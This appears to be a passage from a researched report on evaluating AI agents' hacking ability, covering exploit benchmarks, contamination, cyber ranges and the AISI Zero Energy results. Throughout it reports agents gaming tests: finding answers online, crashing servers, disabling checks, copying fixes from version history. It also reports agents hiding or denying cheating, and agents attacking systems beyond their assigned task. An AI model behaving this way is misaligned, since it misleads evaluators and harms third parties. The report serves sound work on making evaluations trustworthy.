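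Both judges scored all 313 secrets captured by the other five models. They agreed on 294 (93.9%), and human reviewers decided the other 19. This saves experts a lot of time, but Wang and colleagues treated agreement between the judges as final, and two models that read the same transcript with the same instructions could make the same mistake. For example, both might believe an agent's confident but wrong account of which flaw it had used. The judges also received the exploit files, so they could check the agent's account against them.

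### Scores since May 2026

Later scores are much higher, but the conditions have also changed. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 120 out of 898 (13.4%). In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gave 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. GPT-5.5 is unlikely to have almost doubled its ability within weeks under the same name, so most of its rise probably comes from how OpenAI ran the test.

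OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, lists these results:

| Model | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 did much better than Opus 5. For its own models, OpenAI used an updated version of the benchmark with 869 tasks, which keeps the agent offline throughout the run and still requires both the secret and the judge's approval. OpenAI also removed the six-hour time limit for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but says this made little difference. These differences in testing make results harder to compare between the companies than between Astra and Sol.

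### Exploits of the wrong flaw

In the 90 GPT-5.5 runs that the judges disallowed, the agent had still run unauthorised code on the target. Across all seven models in May, agents obtained 206 of the 575 captured secrets by such unintended routes. Wang and colleagues read the records and found that the agent had usually come across a more powerful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, the agent decided that the assigned flaw was not exploitable and searched the rest of the program by reading code or, in a few cases, by fuzzing.

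Wang and colleagues exclude these runs from the main score because they would distort the comparison between agents. Like the strict rule in *SEC-bench Pro*, the exclusion is meant to stop an agent from replacing the assigned flaw with an easier or already familiar one. A bank deciding how quickly to install a patch would also learn little from an attack on a flaw that the patch doesn't fix.

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows why it can matter to exclude exploits of flaws other than the assigned one. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take full control of the program. OpenAI warns that its ExploitBench results may be inflated because such a run doesn't show that the model can exploit the assigned flaw.

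The case for counting unintended solutions is that an attacker does not care which flaw works. Wang and colleagues themselves regard the rejected runs as an important sign of capability, because the agents found and exploited flaws that nobody had pointed out to them. OpenAI saw a stronger example in a private test built from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra's exploits used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI is disclosing to the maintainers. Finding a zero-day achieves more than the task required, so a rule that ignored it would understate what the model can do.

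Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that cheating and competence are the same capability in security benchmarks, because an agent that attacks the benchmark is using the ability being tested, which is finding and exploiting weaknesses. This describes the agent correctly, but it does not justify adding such runs to the score. An agent that breaks into the grading system has shown that it can break into one grading system, which may be little evidence that it can find the hundreds of flaws in the tasks.

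Wang and colleagues publish both totals, which preserves most of the information. The lower total better indicates how dangerous a given flaw has become. The higher total is closer to what an agent could do to an outdated machine, but it mixes flaws the agent remembered with flaws it discovered, and only the discovered ones suggest that fully updated software is at risk.

### A crash in the agent's own code

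An agent can also earn credit for a flaw that the target does not have. Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate this with BrokenBench, a fictional benchmark in which an agent examines C programs that each contain one known vulnerability. The agent writes a fuzzing harness to test a program, but the harness itself contains a memory error and crashes. The agent attributes the crash to the program and reports a vulnerability. The grader checks only whether something crashed in the test environment, so it records a successful find.

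The same thing could happen with the image reader. Suppose the agent's harness sets aside too little memory for each picture before passing it on. A large picture overflows that space, the harness crashes, and the agent concludes that the image reader cannot handle large pictures. The agent has not cheated, and its report may be sincere and detailed, but a maintainer would still waste time investigating it.

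Comparing the target before and after the maintainers' fix would expose the mistake, because the agent's harness crashes with both versions. The grader could better protect against it by accepting only the input file and running it on a clean copy of the target, where the large picture would display normally. Requiring the agent to retrieve a secret value would also work, since crashing its own program gives it no new access. A judge would probably notice the error if it checked which program had crashed, but might miss it if it relied on the agent's summary.

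These protections are weaker in a search for unknown flaws, where no repaired version exists for comparison. They are weaker still for a software library, a collection of functions that other programs call, because a library does nothing until a program calls it. The program the agent uses to do this, called a harness, is then part of the evidence. An expert has to decide whether the library is faulty or the harness called it in a way its developers never allowed.

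Abdelnabi and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which an agent accidentally repairs a flaw and then fails to find it. Someone who looked only at the final answer would conclude that the agent had missed the flaw. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend monitoring the run as well as checking its outcome, by recording the code the agent writes, the tools it uses and the files it opens from outside its environment. They acknowledge that full monitoring is demanding and would not remove every source of error. ExploitGym's judges do part of this monitoring when they read the transcript afterwards. BrokenBench is invented, so it illustrates how a weak oracle can fail but can't be used to estimate how often real ones do.

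### What an incomplete answer list hides

Testers who let an agent search freely would like to know two things, how many of its reports are correct and how many flaws it missed. The usual measures are precision and recall:

precision = correct reports / all reports

recall = flaws found / all flaws in the program

Suppose an agent searches the current version of the image reader and reports 20 different flaws, of which experts confirm 15. Its precision is 15/20, or 75%. Its recall depends on how many flaws the image reader contains. If there are 20, recall is also 75%, but if there are 150, it is 10%. Nobody knows the total, because someone would have to have found every flaw already.

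An agent can achieve high precision just by being cautious. If it reported only the flaw it was surest of, it could score 100% and leave the others for an attacker to find. Because an agent can leave real flaws unreported, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a program is safe.

A benchmark with known flaws measures recall on those flaws, not on all the flaws in the program. Even the number of tasks that an agent could solve may be unknown. Wang and colleagues have known exploits for the kernel flaws from Google's kernelCTF competition, but not for every flaw in the set, and some may be impossible to exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17.5%, but if some flaws are impossible to exploit, its share of the exploitable ones is higher. That share is at most 66% (157/239), because all the agents together exploited 239 of the intended flaws in the May experiments,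 counting some longer runs.

GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% in September, or about 368 of the 869 tasks in the newer version. If those tasks are otherwise comparable, Mythos Preview's share in May was at most about 43%. Mythos Preview's results had not changed, but many more of the flaws were known to be exploitable because a stronger model had exploited them.

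## Memorised answers, leaked answers and shortcuts

Even a strict check on an agent's answer may not show how the agent got it. Suppose a benchmark includes the image reader with the missing size check, and an agent submits a picture that crashes only the old version. The agent may have found the flaw by reading the code. But if someone has published a report on the flaw, the model may have learned the answer in training, or the agent may have found the report online during the test. And if the grader has a defect, an agent may earn credit without crashing the image reader.

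OpenAI reported that, when tested on ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra recalled a published flaw from its training and exploited it instead of the assigned one. Researchers use the term "contamination" when a model's training data contains test answers or close hints of them.

Hamin and Edelman (2025) describe examples of the other two problems from old test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 looked up solutions to Cybench puzzles on the web and submitted the secret strings they found there. On CVE-Bench, which asks agents to attack a server through a known flaw, some agents overloaded the server instead. The grader recorded a success because it checked only that the server had stopped responding. Both are shortcuts, ways to score without using the ability the test should measure.

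CAISI counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it. The agent need not have broken a stated rule, because the score is misleading either way. A language model searched the records for such runs, and people confirmed each successful case. Since the search may have missed some, these rates are minimums:

| Test | Shortcut | Share of runs |
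|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing ordinary bugs) | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks in order to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashing the server without the assigned flaw | 4.8% |

The rates are low, but they are shares of all runs, including failures. If agents succeeded in 20% of the CVE-Bench runs, for example, shortcuts would account for almost a quarter of their successes. CAISI also reported that several models found shortcuts in the same few of the 15 CVE-Bench tasks, so a handful of badly built tasks can distort a comparison.

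### Memorised answers

A common check for contamination is to compare a model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Wang, Shi and colleagues did this for four models on CyberGym:

| Model | Older flaws reproduced | Newer flaws reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
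| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. This is some evidence that memory doesn't have a large effect. But each model succeeded on at most 11 newer flaws, too few to detect a moderate effect. GPT-4.1's success rate was about 40% lower on the newer flaws, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

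Other researchers have also found little sign of contamination. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, tested models on 834 samples of Linux kernel code and found no measurable advantage from contamination. *PentestEval* (2025) found no consistent advantage on flaws disclosed before the cutoff, although it gave the models information about each flaw, which left them less to remember. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of whether agents can dismiss false alarms from code scanners, gave three models only the name of each test case and asked whether the code was vulnerable. They were right between 49.8% and 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. This test would detect a memorised list of answers, but not answers that a model recalls only when it sees the code.

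These findings may not carry over to the strongest models. Remembering a flaw helps an agent little if it can't turn the memory into a working input, and the models in the CyberGym comparison failed at least 87% of the time. Astra, by contrast, could build a full exploit from a flaw it recalled. Outsiders also can't inspect the training data of most commercial models. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) did not find PrimeVul, a public collection of vulnerable code, in the web archive Common Crawl, but could not rule out that developers had obtained it elsewhere.

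OpenAI built its private V8 test because it suspected that memorisation had inflated Astra's ExploitBench score. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the test contains 20 high-severity flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reported at the launch that Astra scored 39.0% on this test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. On the public set, Astra had scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%.

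Memory probably explains only part of this fall. The public score pools five attempts and credits partial progress, whereas the new score measures only how often the models ran unauthorised code. The new score presumably averages over repeated attempts, since 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which isn't a whole number. The new flaws may also be harder. The check does show that Astra can exploit V8 flaws it could not have memorised, and that it does so far more often than Sol. The gap looked much smaller on the public set, where Astra had reached the maximum score. Both rates on the new set are rough, though, because it has only 20 flaws.

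A test set of flaws announced after a model's training cutoff protects against memorised answers only until developers train a newer model. The announcement dates can also mislead, because a fix sometimes appears in a project's public code before anyone announces the flaw. A model may also have memorised an older flaw in the same part of the program, as Astra had in V8.

Another approach is to choose tasks without published answers. Wang and colleagues note that complete exploits are not widely available for most ExploitGym tasks, which makes it harder for a model to recall a whole solution. The model may still remember the bug report, and the kernelCTF flaws come with detailed write-ups.

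Test authors can also put a unique random string in their files and later check whether a model can reproduce it. Abdelnabi and colleagues call such strings canaries. If the model reproduces the canary, its training data included the files. But a model that fails to reproduce it may still have seen the answers, because anyone who copies them into a blog post can leave the canary out. Canaries are especially unreliable for historical flaws, because the original bug reports predate the benchmark and don't contain the canary.

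### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent with internet access can look up the answer even to a task that is newer than the model. The obvious countermeasure is to switch off the network, as the security company depthfirst does for its own benchmark (*Introducing dfbench v1*, 2026). CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, but lets agents in cybersecurity tests install software packages and visit approved sites. CAISI had seen agents use the internet legitimately, for example to read documentation. Real attackers also have internet access, so an offline test may understate what an agent could do.

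Cutting off the network does not remove answers from the test's own files. CAISI found that agents had taken a Cybench solution from a configuration file. A project's version history is another common source of answers, because it may include the later change that fixed the bug. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the version history.

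For its benchmark, depthfirst cuts off the code history at the version under test and removes references to the patch. Testers can still miss less obvious hints. OpenAI retired a biology test partly because some versions of its model had inferred from a setting's name that only one of the five options was correct.

The answers and the program that checks them are safer on a system the agent cannot reach, but this protection fails if the agent breaks through the isolation. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest placing marker values in the forbidden areas as well. An agent solving the task as intended has no reason to look there, so testers should not trust the score if a marker appears in the agent's output. An agent could still read an answer and use it without repeating the marker, so output without a marker doesn't prove that the agent stayed out of the forbidden areas.

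### Defects in the test

Removing the answers doesn't help if the grader accepts something other than a solution. Wang, Li and colleagues built BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent audits a benchmark for ways to score without doing the tasks. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks of programming, web browsing and other computer work. It found 219 defects and scored nearly perfectly on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks.

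The audit sorts defects into eight classes. Six of them were the main weakness of at least one benchmark, and four benchmarks had two main weaknesses:

| Main weakness | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | 4 |
| Grader trusts output that the agent can influence | 4 |
| Answers come with the test | 2 |
| Grader runs code or data from the agent | 2 |
| Grader matches text too loosely | 1 |
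| Grader checks something easier than the task | 1 |

The other two classes are model judges that an agent's text can manipulate and agents with more permissions than they need. Most individual defects affected either one task or every task in a benchmark.

The audit measures how much an agent could gain by cheating, which may be very different from what agents gain in practice. BenchJack could pass almost every task in SWE-bench Verified, whereas CAISI found successful shortcuts in about 0.3% of its runs. BenchJack was looking for defects and had studied the benchmark's code, while CAISI's agents were supposed to be fixing bugs. CAISI's records also came from older models. None of the ten audited benchmarks tests cybersecurity, but most of the weaknesses could occur wherever an automatic grader scores an agent's work.

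Wang, Li and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack audited the repaired versions, the share of tasks it could cheat on had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. Further rounds of repair brought that share below 10% in all four and to zero in WebArena and OSWorld, though exploits that BenchJack did not find may remain. The other benchmarks had deeper problems that only a redesign could fix, such as an agent and grader running in the same process.

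CVE-Bench's developers have also closed loopholes. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that two major fixes lowered agents' success rates, so the earlier rates had been too high. CAISI's version of the benchmark had the highest rate of cheating in CAISI's records even though it includes private tasks, which shows that keeping tasks secret doesn't make up for a weak grader.

### Reading the transcripts

Testers can also check the transcript for shortcuts after the test, as ExploitGym's judges do. CAISI has several language models review each transcript and combines their verdicts. These reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what to flag. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with AISI and other testers on building tools for this kind of review.

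Reviewers also need clear rules to judge against. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench barred agents from looking up any further information, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. The new rules allow such downloads but forbid looking up details of the vulnerability, and they state that crashing the server by other means counts as failure. The reviewers raised fewer false alarms with the new rules.

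Failed attempts are far more common than successful ones. Every model in CAISI's records tried to guess the secret string in at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI counts only actions that fall outside the task's scope or break its rules, so its rates are not directly comparable with CAISI's.

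AISI also found that, when asked, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating either, so reviewers have to examine what the models did. AISI checks transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and knows of no successful cheating in those results, but it acknowledges that it can only rule out cheating that it is able to detect. Review may also become harder, since OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

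A memorised answer may leave no trace. *Sifting the Noise* searched 15,636 transcripts for phrases such as "I've seen this before" and found no admissions, but this is weak evidence against memorisation because AISI found such admissions unreliable. The audit at depthfirst also looked at behaviour, removing an example if an agent cited the flaw's CVE number or identified the flaw without opening the faulty file. It would have missed a model that remembered the flaw but opened the file and did not cite the CVE number.

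### Whether skill at hacking is also skill at cheating

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that these problems are worse in security tests than elsewhere. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A security test measures an agent's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses.
2. The test environment is itself software with weaknesses, and the agent is in contact with it.
3. The skill that solves the task also works against the environment.
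4. Attacking the environment can be easier than solving the task.
5. Testers cannot rely on an agent's training to keep it on the intended task.

They conclude that the environment must be more secure than the target. Otherwise, a high score may reflect an attack on the test.

The description of what a security test measures fits tests of exploitation best. An agent that writes a patch, or finds a missing check by reading code, needs to understand weaknesses but may never attack anything. The BenchJack audit found a way to cheat on all ten benchmarks it examined, which strongly supports the claim that test environments have weaknesses.

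Cheating on an exploitation test only sometimes requires the skill that the test measures. Breaking out of a container or into a grader uses that skill, but copying a solution from a website takes no hacking skill, and overloading a server takes little. CAISI's cases of server overloading include one by GPT-4o, one of the older models in its records. Ability may matter more for whether an attempt succeeds, since GPT-5 and o3 were the only models that CAISI found solving Cybench tasks with answers from the web.

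AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tries to cheat, and suggests that training methods matter a great deal. CAISI's *Background*, however, cites a study by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers in which more capable models generally cheated more. Both findings may be right, because the study used impossible versions of common benchmarks, where a model can score only by cheating.

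How well testers build the environment determines whether attacking it is easier than solving the task. Simple tricks worked on most benchmarks in the BenchJack audit, but after three rounds of repair, every attempt on two of them failed. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose telling an agent to cheat and treating the environment as secure if the agent has not succeeded after spending a set amount, such as $10,000. They concede that this does not guarantee security. The result applies only to the agent tested, and a stronger one might succeed for less.

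OpenAI has encouraging but limited evidence that training can keep an agent on task. After agents running ExploitGym had compromised another company's systems, OpenAI built a simulation from the benchmark's hardest tasks, with tempting targets outside the assigned one. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests according to *Path to Astra*, or 48% according to the launch page. The more capable Astra never did, which suggests that greater skill need not bring more cheating. But OpenAI later added a warning to Astra's system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Abdelnabi and colleagues are therefore right that testers should not depend on training alone, but their claim that cheating and competence are the same capability is too broad.

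### Fixed, refreshed and private test sets

A fixed public set lets anyone compare this year's models with last year's, but it soon becomes too easy. In May 2026 the best model that Lee and Brumley tested gained full control on 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws; by September Astra had reached the maximum score. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), describes the same problem in tests that were expected to stay difficult for years. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that training on a test's usual format may also raise a model's score, even if the model has never seen the questions.

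Scores on a fixed test set may still not be comparable, because the scoring can change. OpenAI changed its scoring of ExploitBench slightly between the system cards for Sol and Astra, which raised scores a little. For Astra, it also replaced the public grader of SEC-bench Pro, while keeping to the benchmark's May 2026 version even though a newer one existed.

Abdelnabi and colleagues would prefer benchmarks to be updated regularly, like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. Testers could add newly disclosed flaws at regular intervals, or hold new rounds every few months, as fuzzing competitions do. They could also have agents write the tasks, but if the agent writing them has the same blind spots as the agent being tested, the results won't reveal them.

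Refreshing a test set makes it harder to measure progress. Suppose one model scores 60% on flaws from January and its successor scores 60% on flaws from July. The successor may be no better, or it may have improved but faced harder flaws. If the older model scores only 40% on the July set, the successor is clearly better at those tasks. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same snapshot of its benchmark. Success on the benchmark's hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%.

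Rerunning old models costs money and is possible only while they remain available. In 2025, running all of CyberGym once cost about $3,000 per model, even with extended reasoning switched off. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore suggest that testers keep a stable set of tasks for long-term comparison and supplement it with recent ones.

A private set can stay unchanged for longer because its tasks are not on the web. The dfbench benchmark has 253 private examples containing 910 vulnerabilities, but depthfirst took the vulnerabilities from public disclosures, so a model may know the flaws even if it has never seen the tasks. Testing a commercial model through its developer's service also sends the tasks to that developer's computers. Outsiders cannot check the results, which is a particular concern with dfbench because depthfirst includes its own model in the comparison. CAISI suggests that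 testers publish transcripts for a representative part of a set and hold back the rest, so others can look for shortcuts without every task being exposed.

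## Test networks and software with no planted flaw

A private test set hides the answers from the agent, but the testers still chose every flaw in advance, so the agent can assume there is something to find. Someone attacking a real company can't assume this, because the company's software may be up to date, its defences may work, and its staff may notice the intruder. Some testers therefore set up targets without adding or selecting a flaw, and see whether the agent can get in. They use ordinary commercial products and cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for attack and defence exercises).

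### Five parts of realism

A test's realism is easier to judge by considering five properties separately. A test may use current software, meaning the versions people run today with the latest updates. It may be large, so that the agent has to work through many machines or millions of lines of code. It may have working defences, the protections a careful organisation would switch on. It may have staff who respond to alerts and shut the intruder out. And it may have no prepared route, meaning that the testers planted no weakness and may not know whether a way in exists.

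Most tests have only some of these properties. SEC-bench Pro uses complete browser engines, but in old versions with known flaws. In OpenAI's browser assessment of GPT-6 Astra, nobody had chosen a flaw in advance, but some of the usual protections were missing. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines in seven segments, where the designers left weak points such as default passwords. In the static runs, nobody opposed the agent, and in a little over four hours it took over 11 of the 13 machines it had discovered. A run without opponents can't show whether a security team would have stopped the agent early or missed it altogether.

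Ghanem, who has designed ranges at AISI, adds that ranges should include dull work. Attackers on a real network spend much of their time on tasks such as learning which machines exist and following leads that go nowhere. Capture-the-flag puzzles leave these tasks out because they would bore human players, but Ghanem thinks testers can learn a lot from how models handle them. Clues should also be consistent across the network, so that a document on one machine reveals something true about another. Tools that assemble ranges automatically from stock parts tend to lose this consistency.

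Ghanem says such ranges are scarce because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. The ranges on sale are mostly for training, and they often demonstrate one vulnerability and give the player little else to try. AISI decided to build its own, running many virtual machines on powerful servers so that it could include Windows and connect the machines as a company would.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

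AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network, where an agent must steal data from a protected internal database. AISI planted a route to the database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this route as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. A planted route makes grading easier because testers can list the steps beforehand and measure how far an unsuccessful agent got.

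AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the range. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that AISI was already building harder tests with active defences.

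Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI has used so far, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The network has separate Windows domains for general company use, management and research. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that automatically guards individual machines.

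AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models can discover and exploit a way through such a network when nobody has intentionally planted one. Two models found a way through.

The agents started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems. They had to gain administrative control of the research systems and prove it by obtaining a secret that belongs to the main administrator's account. This check resembles ExploitGym's, but the testers did not need to invent a secret because every real network of this type has one. AISI gave the agents only the objective.

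Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours in the headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the test. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares passing a test with building one, and AISI has no recorded time for human attackers to compare with the models' times.

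The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI found this striking and had not seen it in its earlier ranges. The new design may be part of the reason, since standard techniques are often enough on a range with a planted route, and an agent there has little need to invent new ones.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the result a rapid advance since April. The models have clearly advanced, but it is unclear by how much because AISI cannot measure how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. AISI has also run only OpenAI's models on the new range, so nobody knows how Mythos Preview or its successors would do. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

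### Which way each caveat points

AISI published many caveats with these results. Some mean the models would do worse against a real company, others mean they would do better, and a few could have either effect.

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky requests, and offers a version with fewer refusals only to approved security users. But AISI was right to disable the safeguards to measure the model's underlying ability, because a refusal would otherwise have looked like a failure. Results with the safeguards on would also have been of little use to anyone worried about an attacker who gets around the safeguards.

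No security staff watched the network, so the results overstate an attacker's chances against a company that has such staff. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give a security team time to act if something alerted them. Irregular's set of short tasks provides some evidence on how well models avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in every completed run, had a perfect average in both network attack and vulnerability research but scored only 52% in evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, scored 51% in evasion. AISI's range could not reveal this weakness because nobody was trying to catch the agents.

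AISI also turned off a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in a part of memory separate from the rest of the system, because it worked badly in nested virtual machines. Nesting virtual machines gives AISI close control over a range and makes it fairly safe to run vulnerable software there, but here it made the test less realistic. The software updates dated from before September 2026, so they were at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Both conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than a fully protected network, but they matter less in a comparison with companies that install updates late or leave protections off.

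The network was small and had no cloud services, which could bias the result either way. A small network contains fewer mistakes to exploit but also less to search. Most organisations rely on cloud services to manage their users' accounts, which can give intruders more ways in. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes human testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) breaking into two organisations and obtaining cloud-related credentials at both. Zero Energy also had no real users, who might have chosen poor passwords but might also have reported something odd. The agents had no internet access, which probably made their task harder than a real attacker's.

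The most awkward caveat is that a wrongly configured router let the models reach protected internal systems that should have been accessible only after they had broken into machines at the network's edge. The NCSC had helped to review the architecture, but a design review may not catch a mistake in setting up the equipment. AISI says that the models in effect began from assumed compromise, like an attacker who already has a foothold. The result therefore overstates their ability to break in from outside, but it is still good evidence that they can take control once inside.

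CAISI's broad definition of cheating would arguably cover any run that relied on the router. AISI's interpretation seems more useful, because taking over a network from a foothold is itself a realistic task. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's ranges at the time assumed initial access. The next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point outside the network and another with a foothold, so that AISI can measure the ability to break in separately from the ability to take over the network.

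### Current products in FrontierCyber

Zero Energy had no prepared route, but it was an invented network with slightly old software. Irregular's benchmark FrontierCyber uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge sets a security goal that testers can verify, but Irregular doesn't plant a vulnerability or define a path to the goal. Some challenges may require a new vulnerability (a zero-day), while in others the model can exploit a known one in a realistic configuration, so solving a challenge doesn't always mean finding a zero-day.

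GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty predictions were not very accurate. Sol did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. Such errors are expected, since testers can't know how hard a flaw is to find when they don't know of one. Defenders should therefore be cautious about treating "solves 39% of Hard challenges" as a measure of skill. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both attempted the same challenges.

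The Elite challenges appear to mark a limit, but there may be few of them. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol's 34 successes must come from at least 195 Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, because its success rate was never above about 17%. That leaves at most about 30 Elite challenges, and some of those may have no solution. A failure on a benchmark with a known flaw shows that the agent missed something, but a failure on a current product might mean only that the product is secure against that attack.

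Irregular's examples from the test show that realism can vary within one benchmark. GPT-6 Astra found a memory error in the latest release of a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran its own code on the server. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. The model also exploited a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised process away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would need a second exploit to take over an ordinary user's browser. Irregular is reporting the new vulnerabilities to the parties responsible.

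Irregular uses CyScenarioBench to test how well a model can work through a network, which is a different task from attacking a product. Its ten scenarios are long operations in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover when a step fails. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The same model succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, which AISI considers its hardest range. AISI may have allowed more time, or Irregular's scenarios may include obstacles that Zero Energy lacks. Either way, success on one organisation's hardest network does not guarantee success on another's.

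Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI used different standards for hardening, so this may not conflict with AISI's result on Zero Energy, a hardened network. Zero Energy had stronger protections than AISI's earlier ranges, but some of its protections were off. A network also gives an attacker many machines and connections to combine, so finding a way through one may be easier than defeating a single, very well protected product.

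### From a solved range to a real company

The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra could breach a real company does not follow directly from its success on Zero Energy. The argument needs several premises:

1. The model can reliably take over Zero Energy without human help.
2. It would do about as well on other networks with similar protection.
3. The company's network is no better protected than Zero Energy.
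4. The company's staff would not stop the attack in time.
5. An attacker could use the model without its safeguards.

The evidence for the first premise is strong for cases where the attacker already has a foothold. The two Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, and AISI reports that no human helped them.

The second is less certain. All 23 runs took place on the same network, with the same faulty router, so they show only how consistently a model performs there. GPT-6 Astra's results on CyScenarioBench are some evidence that its skill carries over to other networks, though they suggest it would be less reliable on them. AISI could provide better evidence by building several networks to a similar standard, but this would be slow, at five months each.

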